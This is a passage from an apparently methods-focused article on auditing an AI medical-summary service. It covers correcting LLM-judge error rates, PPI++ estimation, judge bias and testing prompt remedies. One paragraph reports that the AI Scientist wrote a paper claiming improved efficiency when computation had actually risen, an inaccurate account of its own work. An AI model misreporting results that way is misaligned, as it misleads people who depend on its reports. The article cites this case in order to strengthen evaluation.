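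The auditors should report kappa separately for each item in the codebook, because an average could hide poor agreement on the primary outcome when agreement on advice is good. If two coders can't agree on an item, their verdicts are a poor standard for testing software on it. After measuring agreement, the coders settle their differences, and the auditors test the software against the agreed verdicts.

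### Correcting an LLM judge

An LLM judge can apply the codebook to the remaining 900 summaries. It should receive the source, the summary and the sheet of results, but not the name of the system that wrote the summary. The auditors then compare its verdicts with the agreed human ones and calculate its sensitivity and specificity.

The share of summaries that the judge flags is not the true rate. It includes the overstated summaries that the judge catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

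observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the psychiatry study, for example, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 44.6% of abstracts for spin, with a reported sensitivity of 1.00 and specificity of 0.91. The corrected rate is (0.446 + 0.91 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.91 − 1), or about 39%. With the unrounded specificity (110 correct verdicts out of 120), it is just under 40%.

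False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If only 5% of abstracts contained spin, about 63% of this judge's flags would be false. False alarms could therefore be a worse problem when auditing a good summarizing service than a bad one.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For the psychiatry study, counting each of its 60 test abstracts once, the formula gives a range of about 29% to 47%. Treating the judge's error rates as exactly known would give 35% to 43%, which is far too narrow. Neither range accounts for the differences between the test abstracts and the psychiatry abstracts.

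*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how imprecise a corrected rate can be when the validation sample is small. In its example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. If overstatement is rare, auditors need human verdicts on many sound summaries as well as on the ones the judge flags.

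The formula can also give impossible values. If the psychiatry judge had flagged 6% of abstracts, the corrected rate would be about −3%. This could happen by chance, or because the judge's specificity was higher on those abstracts than in the test.

### When a judge is worth using

For a single estimate, the judge may add little. Suppose the true rate is 30% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. If 300 human verdicts are used to measure the judge's errors, the corrected estimate from all 1,200 summaries has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 300 human verdicts alone give a margin of about 6 points, and even perfect coding of all 1,200 summaries would reduce it only to 5. The website's owners should therefore base their first published rate on the human coding.

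A method called PPI++ makes better use of both sets of verdicts. It starts with the human coders' rate, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the full sample than of the coded part. Suppose the humans find overstatement in 31% of their 300 summaries, while the judge flags 36% of those 300 and 34% of the full sample. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 31% + 0.8 × (34% − 36%), or 29.4%. The weight is set to make the estimate as precise as possible.

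The judge becomes more useful when the auditors compare several models or prompts and have thousands of summaries to code, but its error rates may differ from one model or prompt to another. Suppose two models both overstate 30% of findings, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.90 for the first model but 0.80 for the second, perhaps because the second writes in a more confident style. The judge then flags 34% of the first model's summaries and 41% of the second's. If the auditors correct both figures with the first model's error rates, they get 30% and 39%, so the correction increases a false difference from 7 percentage points to 9.

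Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two LLM judges marked exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for different models could reverse a comparison, giving a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ held up better in Fiedler's simulations because it used human verdicts on each model's answers. Auditors should therefore have people code some summaries from every model and prompt they compare.

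### Judges that share the writer's faults

An LLM judge may accept an overstatement for the same reason that another LLM wrote it. For example, the LLMs that rated the summaries for Yun and colleagues had themselves responded strongly to spin. Using a judge from a different company may help, but isn't certain to. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large is unrelated to Gemma but also did much worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's (0.09 against 0.38).

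Agreement between several LLM judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 160 conference abstracts that human reviewers also graded. On the importance of the research, the LLMs' agreement with one another was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the humans was between 0.04 and 0.31. The LLMs don't account for the whole gap, because the two sets of figures come from slightly different formulas and the human reviewers were also inconsistent. Even so, matching verdicts from three LLMs can't replace validation against people.

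The judge also needs information that the writer may have ignored or never received. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the system's paper still reported improved efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues point out that automated reviewers often receive the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a paper is consistent rather than whether it answers the original question. The sheet of results includes the registered primary outcome, so the judge can use it to check independently whether the original question was answered.

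### Testing remedies

Once the auditors know the rate, they can test whether changing the website's prompt, its source text or both reduces it. One useful experiment would compare the current prompt with one that tells the model to state the primary result, say who was studied and match its claims to the evidence. It would also compare abstracts with full papers as the source. Singha Roy and colleagues found that full documents and careful instructions worked much better together than separately, but they studied long research reports.

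For each of the 120 papers, a computer would randomly assign 40 runs, ten to each combination of prompt and source. Doing the runs in random order would prevent an unannounced change to the model from affecting only one combination. The judge would code all 4,800 summaries, and people would code a random sample from each group.

This experiment costs far less than the randomized trial with press offices, which could refuse the suggested edits. Here every summary is generated from its assigned prompt and source, so refusals can't weaken the measured effect. The model can still fail to follow the instructions, but that is part of what the experiment measures.

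Using the same papers in every group also improves precision. Suppose the new prompt lowers the rate from 30% to 20%. The margin of error for the difference would be about 7 percentage points with 120 different papers for each prompt, but about 4 points with the same 120 papers, if the papers that are hard to summarize under one prompt are mostly hard under the other (a correlation of 0.8). With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the measured rate would fall from 34% to 26%, so the uncorrected figures would understate the improvement.

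To test remedies for inherited spin, auditors can use the paired-text design, having the model summarize both the original abstract and a version rewritten without spin. Yun and colleagues did this, but they measured the effect with ratings from other LLMs. Coding the summaries directly would show which faults carry over. A good remedy should bring summaries of the original abstracts closer to what the results support, not just make the two sets of summaries alike.

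A prompt could also reduce overstatement by making the summaries uninformative, for example if the model writes only "more research is needed." The coders should therefore record whether each summary states the main finding correctly. Before the website adopts a new prompt, it should randomly assign patients to read summaries from the old or new version and ask them what they think the study found.

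### Updates and different users

An audit of an AI service can go out of date as soon as the company updates the model, unlike the 2014 study of press releases, which described a fixed set of texts. Auditors should record the model version, date, settings and full prompt, and repeat the audit after each important change. In each repeat, they should keep about half of the papers to compare versions on the same material, and replace the rest with recent ones in case the old papers have entered the training data.

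The judge can also change between audits. If the measured rate then falls, the summaries may have improved, or the new judge may just be more lenient. Running the new judge on the stored summaries from the previous audit would separate the two explanations. People would still need to code a sample of the new summaries, because the judge may make different errors on them.

If the website lets patients type their own requests, the audit needs more than one standard prompt. Patients may ask for a single sentence, an explanation for a child, or an answer to "Should I try this?" The auditors could sample real requests, remove names and medical details, and assign the requests to papers at random.

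The advice rule would also have to change. A patient who asks whether to try evening walks has requested advice, so the coder should not count advice as a fault in itself, but should judge whether it fits the evidence. For the invented study, a good answer would be that the trial did not show that evening walks lengthen sleep, although the women who took them felt they slept better.
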